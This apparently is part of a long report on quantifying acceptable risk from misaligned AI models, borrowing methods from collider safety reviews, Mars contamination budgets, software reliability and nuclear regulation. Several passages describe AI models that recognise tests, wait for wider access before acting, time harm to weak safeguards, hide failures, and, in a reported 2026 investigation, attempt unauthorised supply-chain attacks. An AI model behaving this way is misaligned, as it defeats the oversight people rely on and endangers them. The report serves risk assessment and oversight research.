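| Basis of the bound | Chance of disaster in ten years, at most | Expected deaths at the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Moon, least cautious assumptions | 1 in 50 billion | 0.12 |
| Supernovae, rapid destruction of the Earth | 1 in 50 million | 120 |
| Supernovae, slow destruction of the Earth | 1 in 500,000 | 12,000 |
| Moon, more cautious assumptions | 1 in 500,000 | 12,000 |
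| Moon, most cautious assumptions | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |

A 1 in 50 million chance of killing all 6 billion people on Earth amounts to 120 expected deaths. Kent argued that nobody would have authorised an experiment that was certain to kill 120 people. If people are averse to risk and consider a large loss of life at least as bad as the same number of separate deaths, the 1 in 50 million chance is at least as bad as 120 certain deaths.

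The first version of the Brookhaven review had weaker bounds, and it described one of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent's criticism, the revised version tightened the calculation by a factor of ten, removed the phrase and stated that it was not trying to decide what risk was acceptable. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study of whether courts could stop such experiments, notes that the revised paper included thanks to Kent, though the study quotes the older, uncorrected figures for the bounds. Kent complained that the US government had authorised the experiment partly on the basis of the first version, and that as far as he knew Brookhaven never sought approval again.

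Kent also applied an ordinary frequency limit to the collider. British rules for radioactive waste sites capped the risk of an event that would typically kill about five people at 1 in a million a year. Scaled to 6 billion deaths, that limit becomes roughly 1 in a million billion a year. The supernova bound was about 2 million times weaker. People involved in policy at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and at Brookhaven discussed a more lenient comparison, with the chance that an asteroid wipes out humanity, which Kent put at between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion a year. He rejected this comparison because a natural danger does not justify adding an avoidable one. Both sides compared a doubt about physics with a yearly frequency and disagreed only about which frequency to use.

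The strongest reply to Kent is that a bound is different from a credence. The supernova evidence shows that the risk is at most 1 in 50 million, but it could be zero, as Kent agreed it is if current theory is right. The 120 expected deaths are therefore a maximum. If a physicist has a 1% credence that dangerous strangelets are possible at all, multiplying that by the supernova bound gives a risk of at most 1 in 5 billion, or 1.2 expected deaths.

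This multiplication assumes that the theory and the supernova bound would not fail together. Kent warned that they might, because physicists need some theory to work out what strangelets would do in space. Jaffe and colleagues gave the example of strangelets that last long enough to escape from the collider into nearby matter but decay before reaching a star, in which case the supernova bound would not apply. They thought this implausible and wrote that "no limit is possible" if one allows arbitrarily bad physics.

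AI assessors face a similar problem with a model that behaves well in every test because it recognises the tests. No test result rules out such a model, so the assessor has to decide how much credence to give that possibility. The physicists had a well-tested theory that made dangerous strangelets unlikely, independently of the evidence from the Moon and supernovae. AI developers have no comparable theory of which goals a training process will produce. They also have no record of billions of years of natural trials for a new AI model.

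### When the argument itself may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, raised a different objection to very small probabilities. A scientist who calculates that a disaster has a 1 in a billion chance has calculated the chance assuming that the argument is sound. The overall probability is

P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if the argument is flawed) × P(flawed).

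Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if it does. The second term of the formula then contributes 1 in a million, which is a thousand times the calculated risk. If the disaster did happen, the most likely explanation would be an error in the report.

Ord and colleagues chose the 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw as an illustration and thought it rather optimistic. A study of biomedical papers estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Papers can also have serious flaws and never be retracted. The supernova argument had about 30 steps, so a 1 in 10,000 chance of error in each would give a 0.3% chance of a mistake somewhere in the argument.

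After RHIC had been running for five years, the physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom found a flaw in the arguments that colliders were safe. People could only observe a planet that had survived, so the Earth's survival was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this using estimates of when planets formed, and bounded the risk at less than 1 in a trillion a year. The flaw was therefore harmless, but the experts who approved the experiment had not known that.

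CERN avoided stating a probability when it reviewed the safety of the Large Hadron Collider (LHC). Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, calculated that cosmic rays had already subjected the Earth to the equivalent of about 100,000 complete LHC programmes, and concluded that there was "no basis for any conceivable threat". Ord and colleagues replied that even a proof of impossibility could be wrong. Suppose society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. If the argument was flawed, the chance of disaster would still have to be below 0.15%, and nobody had given a reason to think it was that low.

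Michelangelo Mangano, one of the LHC's reviewers, later spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). A court can do little with such a figure, because the chance that the estimate is wrong is much larger than 10⁻⁴⁰.

Some critics thought that the argument of Ord and his two colleagues would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that even dropping a pencil is safe. Ord and his colleagues answered that there is no known way for a pencil to destroy the world, so refusing to drop it seems just as likely to cause a disaster as dropping it. They also applied the formula to their own paper and found that, even if there were a 90% chance that they were wrong, a calculated risk of 1 in a billion would still rise to about 1 in 10 million.

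For AI, the formula matters most to a developer that claims a very low risk. If a developer's credence in misalignment is 1%, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its reasoning is flawed and the right figure is 10%, the total rises only to 1.009%. If the developer instead claims 1 in a million, the same possible flaw accounts for almost all of the risk. This could also happen in a safety case for one release. Limits as strict as those in aviation are hard to apply to a credence because a single argument can rarely be reliable enough to meet them.

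Several arguments can give more assurance than one if each covers cases where the others fail. The LHC physicists argued that any microscopic black holes would evaporate, and that if they did not, they would keep an electric charge, and similar ones would long ago have stopped inside the Earth without harming it. If they were stable and uncharged, dense stars would have captured similar ones and would not have survived as long as they have. An AI developer could likewise combine evidence about a model's goals with evidence that the model could not do much harm. It would gain little from combining two tests that the same deceptive model could pass.

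### A budget for contaminating Mars

Space agencies worried that microbes on their spacecraft might grow on Mars, making it impossible to tell whether the planet had life of its own. In 1969 the international Committee on Space Research (COSPAR) agreed that the chance of contaminating a planet should be at most 1 in 1,000 over the whole "period of biological exploration", which it took to be the 20 years from 1968. Nations then received shares of that total, according to the National Research Council's *Preventing the Forward Contamination of Mars* (2006).

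COSPAR did not borrow this limit from an industry with a record of accidents. It wrote the limit for a one-time unknown, with a reference period and a way to divide the total. Mission planners estimated their use of the budget with a product:

chance of contamination = microbes on board after cleaning × chance that a microbe survives the flight × chance that the spacecraft hits the surface × chance that the microbe gets out × chance that it grows.

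The planners could estimate most of these factors from laboratory tests, engineering models or past crashes. Nobody had good evidence for the last factor, because it depended on whether an Earth microbe could live anywhere on Mars. Published estimates of it varied by ten orders of magnitude between 1964 and 1978, as the National Research Council describes in an appendix.

The budget worked for a while. *New methodology for assessing the probability of contaminating Mars* put the chance for each of the two Viking landers, launched in 1975, at 6 in a million, so the pair used about 1% of the worldwide allowance. After the landers sent back their results, NASA asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, for a better estimate of the chance that microbes from Earth would grow on Mars. The council's 1978 committee recommended values below 1 in 10 billion near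 the surface away from the poles, 1 in 100 million deeper down and 1 in 10 million at the polar ice caps. The committee said it did so "reluctantly", only because the formula required a number.

No Mars mission ever flew under those values. In 1984 COSPAR replaced the calculation with categories that depended on the planet and the type of mission. A task group reviewed the matter again in 1992 and recommended giving up the formula. It called further attempts to estimate the chance of growth "purely subjective" while crucial data were missing. The National Academies' *Assessment of the 1978 Report* gives the group's reasoning and a calculation meant to show how little use the formula was. With the 1978 figure for growth and plausible values for the other factors, each microbe had about a 1 in 100 trillion chance of contaminating Mars. A spacecraft could therefore carry nearly 100 billion microbes,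 or 100,000 on every square centimetre, and stay within the limit of 1 in 1,000.

The problem arose partly because one factor combined two kinds of uncertainty. Experts in 1991 considered growth very unlikely both because Mars probably had no liquid water and because a suitable microbe would probably not land where there was some. If Mars had no liquid water, no microbe could grow there, however many landed. But each microbe's landing place is a matter of chance, so more microbes mean more risk. If the whole 1 in 10 billion had been a credence that Mars was habitable, 100 billion microbes could not have raised the risk above 1 in 10 billion. By multiplying by the number of microbes, the planners treated the whole figure as chance that varied from one microbe to the next, which could overstate the risk ten-million-fold. A developer would make the same error if it multiplied a 1% credence in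 misalignment by the number of copies of the model in use.

After 1992, landers without life-detection experiments had to be as clean as the Viking craft were before sterilisation. Landers with such experiments also had to be sterilised, which on Viking had cut the permitted number of spores from 300,000 to 30. The National Research Council noted that a limit on contamination combined with a fixed standard of cleaning still implies some value for the chance of growth, although nobody has to state it.

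The Mars budget shows that a regulator can apply a limit to a degree of belief and run missions under it, but that the system fails when nobody can defend the degree of belief. AI companies have made a similar choice by setting capability thresholds and listing safeguards instead of stating a probability of misalignment. But the space agencies could bake the spacecraft, which worked whether or not Mars was habitable, and then count the surviving spores. No known treatment removes harmful goals from a model as reliably, and no equivalent of a spore count can check the result. The stakes are also higher with AI, since a mistake about a powerful model could kill people rather than deprive science of a discovery.

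### Software that may be perfect

No manufacturer can fly software long enough to show that it meets the US limit of 1 catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours. Manufacturers instead rely on careful development, checking and analysis to give confidence that the software has no flaw that could cause such a failure.

Rushby, in *Reliability of Monitored Systems*, calls software perfect if it will never fail in operation. Correct software may still fail, because it does what its specification requires and the specification may be wrong. Few engineers would say that a program is certainly perfect, but they may concede that it could be, and more checking makes that more likely. They can express this as a probability of perfection, which is a credence.

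Rushby also offers a way to read this credence as a frequency. A 99% probability of perfection then means that 99% of the programs that similar engineering teams might have written to solve the same problem would be perfect. An AI developer could consider all the models that its training process might have produced with different random starting points or slightly different data. If 1% of these would be misaligned, a limit on frequency has a clear meaning for the model it trained. This reading helps less if the main doubt is about the training method itself. Then either nearly all of the possible models would be misaligned or nearly none, and the 1% is again only a degree of belief about which is true.

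Confidence that software has no fatal flaw does not guarantee that the software meets an hourly limit on failures. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the software has a fatal flaw. If flawed software would fail once in a million hours, the chance of failure in the first hour is 1 in a billion, which equals the limit. If it would fail once in 1,000 hours, the chance is 1 in a million, a thousand times the limit. In both cases, the chance that the software ever fails is at most 1 in 1,000, even if all aircraft of that type together fly a billion hours. A part that failed at random at an average rate of once in a billion hours would have a 63% chance of failing in that time.

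Software with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal flaw therefore fits aviation's lifetime target much better than the random part does, although it may break the hourly limit at first. The lifetime target is that no catastrophe is expected among all aircraft of a type. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection* gives lifetime freedom from failure as one of two reasons for using this kind of probability. The lifetime figure is also the more natural one to limit for a model that the developer releases once, but limiting it would not protect people from a risk concentrated in the first few weeks.

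Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, showed how to combine a credence with a failure rate. They considered safety systems with two channels, either of which can prevent an accident. One is complex and certainly has faults, but engineers can measure how often it fails. The other is so simple and thoroughly analysed that it may be perfect. Engineers cannot find the system's failure rate by multiplying the two channels' failure rates, because situations that make one channel fail often make the other fail too.

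Littlewood and Rushby's argument avoids this. The system fails only if both channels fail on the same occasion, and that cannot happen if the simple channel is perfect. A failure therefore requires the simple channel to be imperfect and the complex one to fail. Whether the simple channel is perfect is a fixed fact about its design, so it does not change how often the complex channel fails on occasions that arise at random. This gives

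chance of system failure ≤ failure rate of the complex channel × probability that the simple channel is imperfect.

If the complex channel fails on 1 demand in 1,000 and there is a 1% chance that the simple one is imperfect, the system fails on at most 1 demand in 100,000. The true figure is probably lower, because the simple channel, even if imperfect, will not always fail when the complex one does. Engineers can compare this product directly with a limit on failures per demand, even though one input is a frequency and the other is a degree of belief.

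However, the assessor is usually unsure of both inputs, and the doubts may be linked. *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, addresses this problem. As an invented example, suppose there is a 10% chance that the engineers misunderstood what the system had to do. If they did, the complex channel fails on 1 occasion in 100 and the simple one has a 10% chance of being imperfect. If they did not, the figures are 1 in 10,000 and 0.1%. Averaging each input separately and then multiplying gives about 12 in a million. Multiplying within each case and then averaging gives about 100 in a million, more than eight times as much.

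The two channels resemble an AI model that may be aligned and the safeguards around it. A disaster caused by misalignment requires the model to be misaligned and the safeguards to fail, so a developer might multiply its credence in misalignment by the safeguards' failure rate. But Littlewood and Rushby's proof assumes that dangerous occasions arise at random. Reactor faults are not timed to coincide with weaknesses in the shutdown system, but a misaligned model might deliberately act when its safeguards are weakest. Safeguards that fail on 1 in 1,000 random attempts might then fail on nearly every attempt the model makes. With a 1% credence in misalignment, the bound would be close to 1% instead of 1 in 100,000.

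A large AI model is also too complex for a claim of perfection to be believable. Perfection is more plausible for the safeguard, such as a physical barrier that cuts the model off from the outside world. The developer could then measure how often the model misbehaves and estimate the probability that the barrier has no gap. A claim of perfection would cover only the use the barrier was built for, because Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems*, define perfection for a specific operating environment. The claim would no longer apply if the developer later connected the model to customers' computers.

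### Mean values in nuclear regulation

American nuclear regulators routinely include credences in a yearly figure. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of 1 in 10,000 a year for the frequency of core damage at a reactor, and under its guidance, analysts compare it with the mean of their estimates. The mean reflects uncertainty about how often parts fail and, if the analysts included competing models of the plant in the calculation, uncertainty about which model is right.

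Suppose engineers disagree about how a reactor's pump seals would behave if they lost cooling. They have a 90% credence that the seals would hold, which gives a core-damage frequency of 20 in a million per year, and a 10% credence that the seals would leak badly, which gives 1,000 in a million. The mean is 118 in a million, above the benchmark of 100 in a million, although the more likely model puts the plant well below it.

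How the seals behave does not change from year to year, so the 10% is the same kind of number as a credence in misalignment. The 10% accounts for 100 of the 118 in a million. Anyone who thinks a frequency limit can never govern a credence would have to reject this calculation too. The remaining objections to using such a limit for AI are about how well anyone can estimate the credence and how the risk is spread over time.

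The reactor and the AI model do differ in how their risk is spread over time. Even with bad seals, the reactor would probably run for decades without core damage, so its risk barely changes from one year to the next. Its chance of core damage over 40 years is about 0.46%, compared with about 0.47% for a plant with a known frequency of 118 in a million a year. Regulators can therefore treat the mean as an ordinary frequency. A misaligned model with a hazard rate of 0.5 a year would be likely to act within two years, so treating the mean this way would overstate the AI model's risk, and by more each year.

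Nuclear analysts also average over models that engineers have already worked out, and they can test a seal to learn which model is right. Besides using the mean, the Commission has analysts check how the result changes under other plausible assumptions, and it considers whether the plant has several independent layers of protection. An AI developer could average over hypotheses about a model's goals in the same way, but it could include only the hypotheses it had thought of, and it would have much weaker tests for choosing between them.

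## When the risk arises and what incident-free use shows

A misaligned version of the model in the running example would probably act within a couple of years, so each year without a disaster is some evidence that the model is aligned. How far a regulator should relax as more such years pass depends on what a misaligned model would have been doing during them.

### How quiet years lower the credence

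Among 10,000 models like the developer's, each with a 1% chance of being misaligned and a hazard rate of 0.5 a year if it is, about 100 are misaligned. Over two years, about 63 of those cause a disaster and 37 don't, while none of the 9,900 aligned models causes one. That leaves 9,937 models without a disaster, of which 37 are misaligned. For someone who knows only that a model has gone two years without a disaster, the credence that it is misaligned falls from 1% to about 0.37%.

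In general, after t years without a disaster,

new credence = p e^(−ht) ÷ (1 − p + p e^(−ht)).

The fraction divides the chance that the model is misaligned and has caused no incidents by the chance that it has caused no incidents, whether or not it is misaligned. This is Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given evidence.

If the developer kept the model for a third year, the risk that year would be 0.37% × 39%, or about 0.15%, compared with 0.39% in the first year. After about six years without an incident, the yearly risk would fall to HSE's limit of 1 in 5,000, but the developer in the example retires the model after two years.

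On this reasoning, old models have an advantage over new ones. Replacing the incident-free two-year-old model with a new one that has a 1% chance of being misaligned raises the coming year's risk from 0.15% to 0.39%. A developer that replaces its models every few months never benefits from incident-free years, unless one model's record is evidence about the next.

The credence that a surviving model is misaligned falls only because 63 others caused disasters. The lifetime risk of 0.63% already includes those disasters, so the falling credence doesn't make the original release any safer.

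How much a quiet record shows depends heavily on the hazard rate. In the table, the credence at release is 1% throughout.

| Hazard rate if misaligned, per year | Risk in the first year | Credence after two quiet years | Risk in the third year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.010% | 0.98% | 0.010% |
| 0.1 | 0.095% | 0.82% | 0.078% |
| 0.5 | 0.39% | 0.37% | 0.15% |
| 2 | 0.86% | 0.018% | 0.016% |
| 12 | 1.00% | Practically zero | Practically zero |

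### Cautious conclusions from failure-free operation

An assessor who doesn't know the hazard rate and chooses a high one to be cautious can end up judging the model safe too soon, as the table shows. With a rate of 12 a year, the model looks very dangerous at release, but six months without an incident cut the credence in misalignment to about 1 in 40,000. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, warned of this problem in assessing safety-critical software. If an assessor assumes that faulty software fails often, a short run without failures makes the software look fault-free.

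Their remedy is to use whichever failure rate gives the highest risk for the next period, given the record so far. For the developer's model after two incident-free years, that is a hazard rate of about 0.4 a year, which gives a third-year risk of 0.15%. No other constant rate or mixture of rates gives a noticeably higher figure. The assessor then doesn't need to estimate h, though the result is somewhat pessimistic. On this worst-case basis, the model would need about 18 incident-free years to meet HSE's limit, instead of six.

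Strigini and Povyakalo give the example of a fleet of cars whose safety software has a 50% chance of being free of faults. After one year without a failure, the chance that a fleet of the same size will go another year without one is above 80%, even in the worst case. If the software starts with a 90% chance of being free of faults, that figure is above 95%. Over longer future periods, the worst-case chance of avoiding failure falls back towards the starting 50% or 90%.

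*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) turned this into a method for introducing driverless vehicles gradually. If a company is 90% sure that a simple vehicle is free of dangerous faults, and wants roughly 95% confidence that no accident will happen, then safe operation so far justifies about five times as much operation in future. If the company keeps adding vehicles at a steady rate, it reaches that limit sooner, so a safe year covers only about the next year and a half. In one of the paper's simulations, quadrupling production in the fifth year cuts the period covered from 7.2 years to 4.5.

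The same applies to a model that gains customers, if a misaligned model's opportunities to do harm grow with its use. If use grows tenfold in the third year, raising the hazard rate from 0.5 to 5, the risk for that year is 0.37% instead of 0.15%, because two years of light use provide little evidence about a year of heavy use.

Aviation already works in steps like these. Rushby and colleagues suggest that certifying a new aircraft type requires confidence only in its first six months or so, when few aircraft are flying. Experience from those months then provides evidence for the next six, when the fleet is larger.

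Even a short failure-free record can rule out the worst possibilities. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) considers an expert who is 99% confident that a program fails on at most 1 demand in 2,000. Because there is a 1% chance that the expert is wrong, and the program might then fail every time, the expert can safely claim only that the chance of failure on the next demand is at most about 1 in 95. After 50 demands without a failure, the bound improves to about 1 in 1,750. The calculation assumes that the 50 demands are typical of real use and that somebody would have noticed any failure. A misaligned model could violate these assumptions by misbehaving only on unusual demands or by hiding its failures.

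### A model that waits

The updating rule assumes that a misaligned model is equally likely to act on any day. It might instead wait for an opportunity good enough for it to succeed, such as control of a company's payments or of the systems that monitor it, and behave exactly like an aligned model until then. In that case, all 100 misaligned models among the imagined 10,000 would still be in use after two years, and the credence would still be 1%.

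Suppose two years without incident encourage the developer to give the model such access at the start of the third, and a misaligned model would then act within a month on average. The risk in the third year is 1.00%, nearly seven times the 0.15% that the updating rule gave. Gradual introduction works for cars because a faulty car does not choose where to fail. If a misaligned model is waiting for a chance to act, any extension of access that its clean record seems to justify could provide that chance.

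*Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025) reports that researchers have observed models scheming, or hiding their goals, in controlled settings where they gave the model a misaligned goal, and that there is preliminary evidence of scheming in models that were not given one. This evidence does not show that a model in ordinary use has hidden a harmful goal for years. A model waiting to act on such a goal would have to conceal it across a huge number of conversations, and if it expected its developer to retire it soon, it might lose its only chance by waiting. It would have less reason to act early if it expected its successors to share its goals.

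*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) analyses a misaligned AI that can partly distinguish tests from real use. Such an AI can have a good chance of reaching deployment and then acting against its developer, and adding more tests can fail to make the developer any more likely to catch it.

Software researchers have studied a similar problem without assuming any intent. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) argue that treating tests as independent can make assessments "extremely optimistic", since a program whose failure rate is too high may still pass a long series of tests. Their companion paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022), allows for failures that come in clusters. A perfect record then has two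 main explanations: the program has no faults, or its failures are clustered and haven't started yet. More testing of the same kind can't distinguish between them. If an assessor is initially 70% sure that the program is fault-free and assigns 10% probability to clustered failures, the worst-case confidence levels off at about 87.5%, however long testing continues.

If the assessor thinks the program almost certainly has some fault, confidence that it is reliable enough can fall as the clean record grows, because the record starts to suggest that the tests were too easy or that nobody noticed the failures. In some scenarios, an assessor can be more confident after a few isolated failures than after none, because isolated failures are evidence against the idea that failures come in clusters. This helps with a driverless car, which can have an occasional accident and still be safer than a human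 driver, but it helps little where even one disaster is unacceptable.

An assessor who is unsure which kind of misaligned model to expect can combine the two cases. Suppose that a misaligned model is equally likely to have a steady hazard rate of 0.5 or to be waiting. Two years without an incident then lower the credence in misalignment from 1% to 0.69%, and ten years lower it only to 0.51%. The drop is limited because an incident-free record reduces only the credence in kinds of misalignment that would have shown themselves by then. The waiting half of the original 1% never shrinks, and after two years it makes up 73% of what remains.

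The hazard can also rise without any plan by the model, because later versions can do more. In Gan's scenario, most of the danger comes in the last few months, so a first year without incidents would be little reassurance.

### Six releases a year

Years without an incident matter less if the developer keeps releasing new models. Suppose it releases six a year, each with the running example's lifetime risk of 0.63%. If their chances of being misaligned are independent, the chance that at least one of the six eventually causes a disaster is about 3.7%. Each further year of releases adds a similar amount, and the total for ten years of releases is about 32%.

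If the training method has one fault that makes either every model misaligned or none, the total risk cannot exceed 1%. Six models would bring it very close to 1%, because six misaligned models would almost certainly cause a disaster before retirement. The other 54 releases in the decade would add almost nothing.

In a third, intermediate case, the developer is 90% sure that its method never produces misaligned models, and otherwise expects one in ten models to be misaligned, at random. Each model taken alone still has a 1% chance of being misaligned.

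| | Independent faults | One shared fault | Method of unknown quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk from one year's six releases | 3.7% | 1.0% | 3.2% |
| Risk from ten years' 60 releases | 32% | 1.0% | 9.8% |
| Credence for the next model after six earlier ones retired without a disaster | 1% | 1 in 40,000 | 0.70% |

The last row shows why the choice matters for a regulator. If faults are independent, a developer's incident-free record doesn't lower the credence that its next model is misaligned. If any fault would be shared, six models retired without incident nearly rule out misalignment in the whole family, provided that misaligned models act at a steady rate. If misaligned models wait instead, the credence stays at 1%. The total risk would still be at most 1%, but every model in use might act at the same time, and the disaster could be much larger.

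A developer also changes its methods, and each change can introduce a new fault. If it adopted a new method every year, and each method had its own 1% chance of a shared fault, the risk over ten years could reach 9.6%.

Six releases a year is an assumption, but developments in 2026 make it plausible. Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.6 in February and Claude Mythos Preview in April. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) compares two later Anthropic models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5, with three successive OpenAI models, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic therefore had at least four models in use inside or outside the company in 2026, not counting smaller models and updates.

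The two years of service are closer to a guess, because a developer can keep running a model long after launching a better one. The total is not very sensitive to this assumption. With independent faults, six releases add 2.3% if each stays in use for one year and 5.1% if each stays for four. Uncertainty about whether faults are shared matters more, especially over a decade.

Internal use before release can last any length of time, and some models, such as Anthropic's "Model 2", may never be released. A period without incidents inside the company is weak evidence about public use. With the internal hazard rate of 0.05 a year assumed earlier, three months without incidents lower a 1% credence in misalignment only to 0.99%. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), a paper on driverless vehicles, finds that evidence from another setting is similarly limited. In its example,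 1,000 clean trials in an earlier setting raise the worst-case confidence from 84% to about 90%, and the prior assumptions limit how much further trials could add.

### What the incidents of 2026 show

The investigation of Mythos 5 followed a security incident at the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026. It found that models from several companies frequently attempted unauthorised supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people install). Mythos 5 attempted them more often than Opus 4.8, and GPT-6 Astra more often than GPT-5.5. Similar behaviour in different companies' models suggests common causes, which is evidence against treating every release as independent. Because the more capable models attempted these attacks more often, an older model's record is also a poor guide to its successor's.

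The incidents are much weaker evidence about a hidden fault. The models attempted these attacks where investigators could find them, whereas a model waiting for a better opportunity would have had reason to hold back. Some models may also have believed that their targets were simulated, which the investigators found hard to interpret. Mythos 5's written reasoning mentioned a possible alignment test in only 2% of runs, so suspicion of being tested doesn't obviously explain its conduct. The investigation shows that models will exceed their instructions, but it can't show whether any has a lasting harmful goal.

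### Telling a steady risk from a waiting model

Minor misconduct would help to distinguish the two. If a misaligned model with a steady hazard rate also committed smaller, detectable offences five times a year on average, six months without one would lower the credence that the model is misaligned from 1% to 0.08%. The credence would fall much more slowly if the only evidence were the absence of disasters. This works only if the developer would notice the offences. Strigini (2025), in slides for a workshop on dependable computing, attaches the same condition when he says that surprise-free operation "under strict monitoring" rightly reassures.

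A waiting model would commit few such offences until its access widened, and then several close together. A developer could test for this by giving wider access to a random half of its customers' copies and comparing the two groups. A similar rate of misconduct per task in both groups would favour a steady hazard. If the rate was much higher in the group with more access, years without incident under restricted access would have been poor evidence of safety. The experiment is dangerous if the wider access is enough to cause a disaster, so the developer would have to start with access that only looks valuable.

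Staged opportunities avoid that danger, but the model may recognise them. Suppose a waiting model has a 30% chance of recognising all of them and would otherwise eventually take one. Clean results then can't lower a 1% credence that the model is waiting below about 0.3%, however many opportunities the developer stages.

A developer that keeps the weights of retired models could also examine them years later with better tools for detecting hidden goals. If a model that caused no incidents while in service turned out to have had a harmful goal, regulators would have strong reason to stop treating incident-free years as reassurance about models of that kind. Finding nothing would reassure them only as far as they trusted the tools, which the developer could first test on models deliberately trained to hide a goal. To learn whether other models trained the same way would share the fault, the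 developer could repeat the training from several random starting points and check whether the same goal appeared.

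## How strict the limit should be when everyone could die

HSE's limit of 1 in 5,000 a year covers accidents that kill 50 or more people, but many people who worry about misaligned AI think it could kill everyone. To extend the limit to that case, we have to decide how much less likely a disaster must be if it kills 160 million times as many people.

### What the slope of an F–N line expresses

The HSE inspectors' line has a slope of −1, so yearly frequency times deaths is constant, at 0.01. At 8 billion deaths, the line allows a yearly chance of 1 in 800 billion, or roughly 1 in a trillion.

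On a line with a slope of −2, the permitted frequency falls with the square of the number of deaths, so an accident that kills ten times as many people must be a hundred times as rare. Drawing such a line means counting one accident that kills 1,000 people as equally bad as a hundred accidents that kill 100 each. The Dutch limit for industrial sites has this slope. According to Risktec's *Societal risk criteria*, a steep line favours designs that are less able to cause very large accidents, but the Dutch limit is restrictive enough to raise doubts about its merits. A line with a slope of −2 through HSE's point allows a yearly chance of extinction of about 8 in 10²¹.

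| Slope of the line through HSE's point | Yearly limit for 1,000 deaths | Yearly limit for 8 billion deaths | Weight of each death in an extinction, compared with a 50-death accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 800 billion | The same |
| −1.5 | 1 in 450,000 | 1 in 10¹⁶ | 13,000 times |
| −2 | 1 in 2 million | 8 in 10²¹ | 160 million times |

Choosing a slope of −2 instead of −1 changes the limit by a factor of 20 for a chemical works that could kill 1,000 people, and by a factor of 160 million for extinction.

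HSE found little support for the steeper lines. *Recent developments in the use of societal risk assessment* (O'Donnell, 2009) describes a literature review for HSE that found little evidence that society is averse to accidents simply because they kill many people at once. People did react more strongly to accidents that they dreaded, that they could blame on a company or government, or that seemed to warn of further danger. A later study for HSE concluded that analysts should leave aversion to large death tolls out of their numerical estimates. Dread and blame would both apply to an AI company whose model killed people, which is a reason for a stricter limit on AI generally, but not for one that tightens faster as the death toll grows.

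The extension also takes the lines far beyond their intended range. HSE's sample lines stop at 10,000 deaths, and the world's population is about 800,000 times that. Even within the usual range, regulators disagree widely. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from 1 in a million, under British rules for transporting dangerous substances, to 1 in 100 billion, under Swiss rules for fixed installations and tunnels. Extending both to 8 billion deaths with a slope of −1 gives yearly limits of 1 in 8 trillion and 1 in 800,000 trillion.

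The developer in the running example still exceeds the limit on all of these lines if a disaster caused by its model would kill everyone. Its first-year risk of 0.39% is about 3 billion times the limit on the least strict line. To comply with even that line, its credence in misalignment would have to be no higher than about 1 in 310 billion, and no safety argument is reliable enough to support that. A regulator that adopted any of these lines would in effect forbid the release of a model unless the developer could show that the model was incapable of killing everyone, whatever its goals.

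HSE's original criterion was less rigid. O'Donnell reports that about 50 of Britain's roughly 1,400 major hazard sites exceeded it. A regulator can work with operators to bring such sites under the limit over time, but it could not correct a failure that caused extinction.

### Counting the people who would never be born

Some people think extinction is much worse than its death toll suggests. Kent asks whether killing everyone would be far worse than killing almost everyone. A straight F–N line can't represent the view that it would be, whatever the line's slope. Even a slope of −2 makes the limit only about 2% stricter for a disaster that kills 100% of humanity than for one that kills 99%. Someone who thinks extinction is far worse needs a separate limit for it.

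*The Paradox of Doom* (2025) explains why the last few deaths might matter so much. Because people die at different times and new generations replace them, the species can seem immortal even though every person dies. Extinction would end that succession, along with humanity's history and any future it might have had.

Kent estimated how many future lives extinction would prevent by assuming that 10 billion people could live on Earth at a time, for 100 years each, over the next billion years. That makes 10¹⁷ lives, about 10 million times the number of people alive at any one time. Counting them tightened his limit on extinction from 1 in 10¹⁵ a year to 1 in 10²². Extending HSE's line to the same number of lives gives a limit of about 1 in 10¹⁹ a year, even with a slope of −1. Kent called the calculation crude and conceded that it is hard to say who suffers the loss if those people never exist.

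The futurist Bruce Tonn reached a similar figure from obligations to future generations. In *Obligations to future generations and acceptable risks of human extinction*, Tonn (2009) derived an acceptable risk from each of three criteria: Fairness, Unfinished Business and Maintaining Options. All the results were at or below 1 in 10²⁰. *Medicine, Futures, and the Prevention of Human Extinction* (Tonn and Tonn, 2025) describes the obligation behind Maintaining Options as preserving options for future generations to explore their own paths. This obligation leads to such a strict limit because extinction would remove every option for everyone who might have lived later.

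The abstract of Tonn's 2009 paper doesn't say what period the figure covers. If it is a yearly limit, it almost equals the result of extending HSE's line with a slope of −2, although the two come from unrelated reasoning. *Human extinction risk and uncertainty* (Tonn and Stiefel, 2014) uses a period of 1,000 years for extinction risks. If the figure covers that period, the yearly limit is a thousand times stricter than the figure itself.

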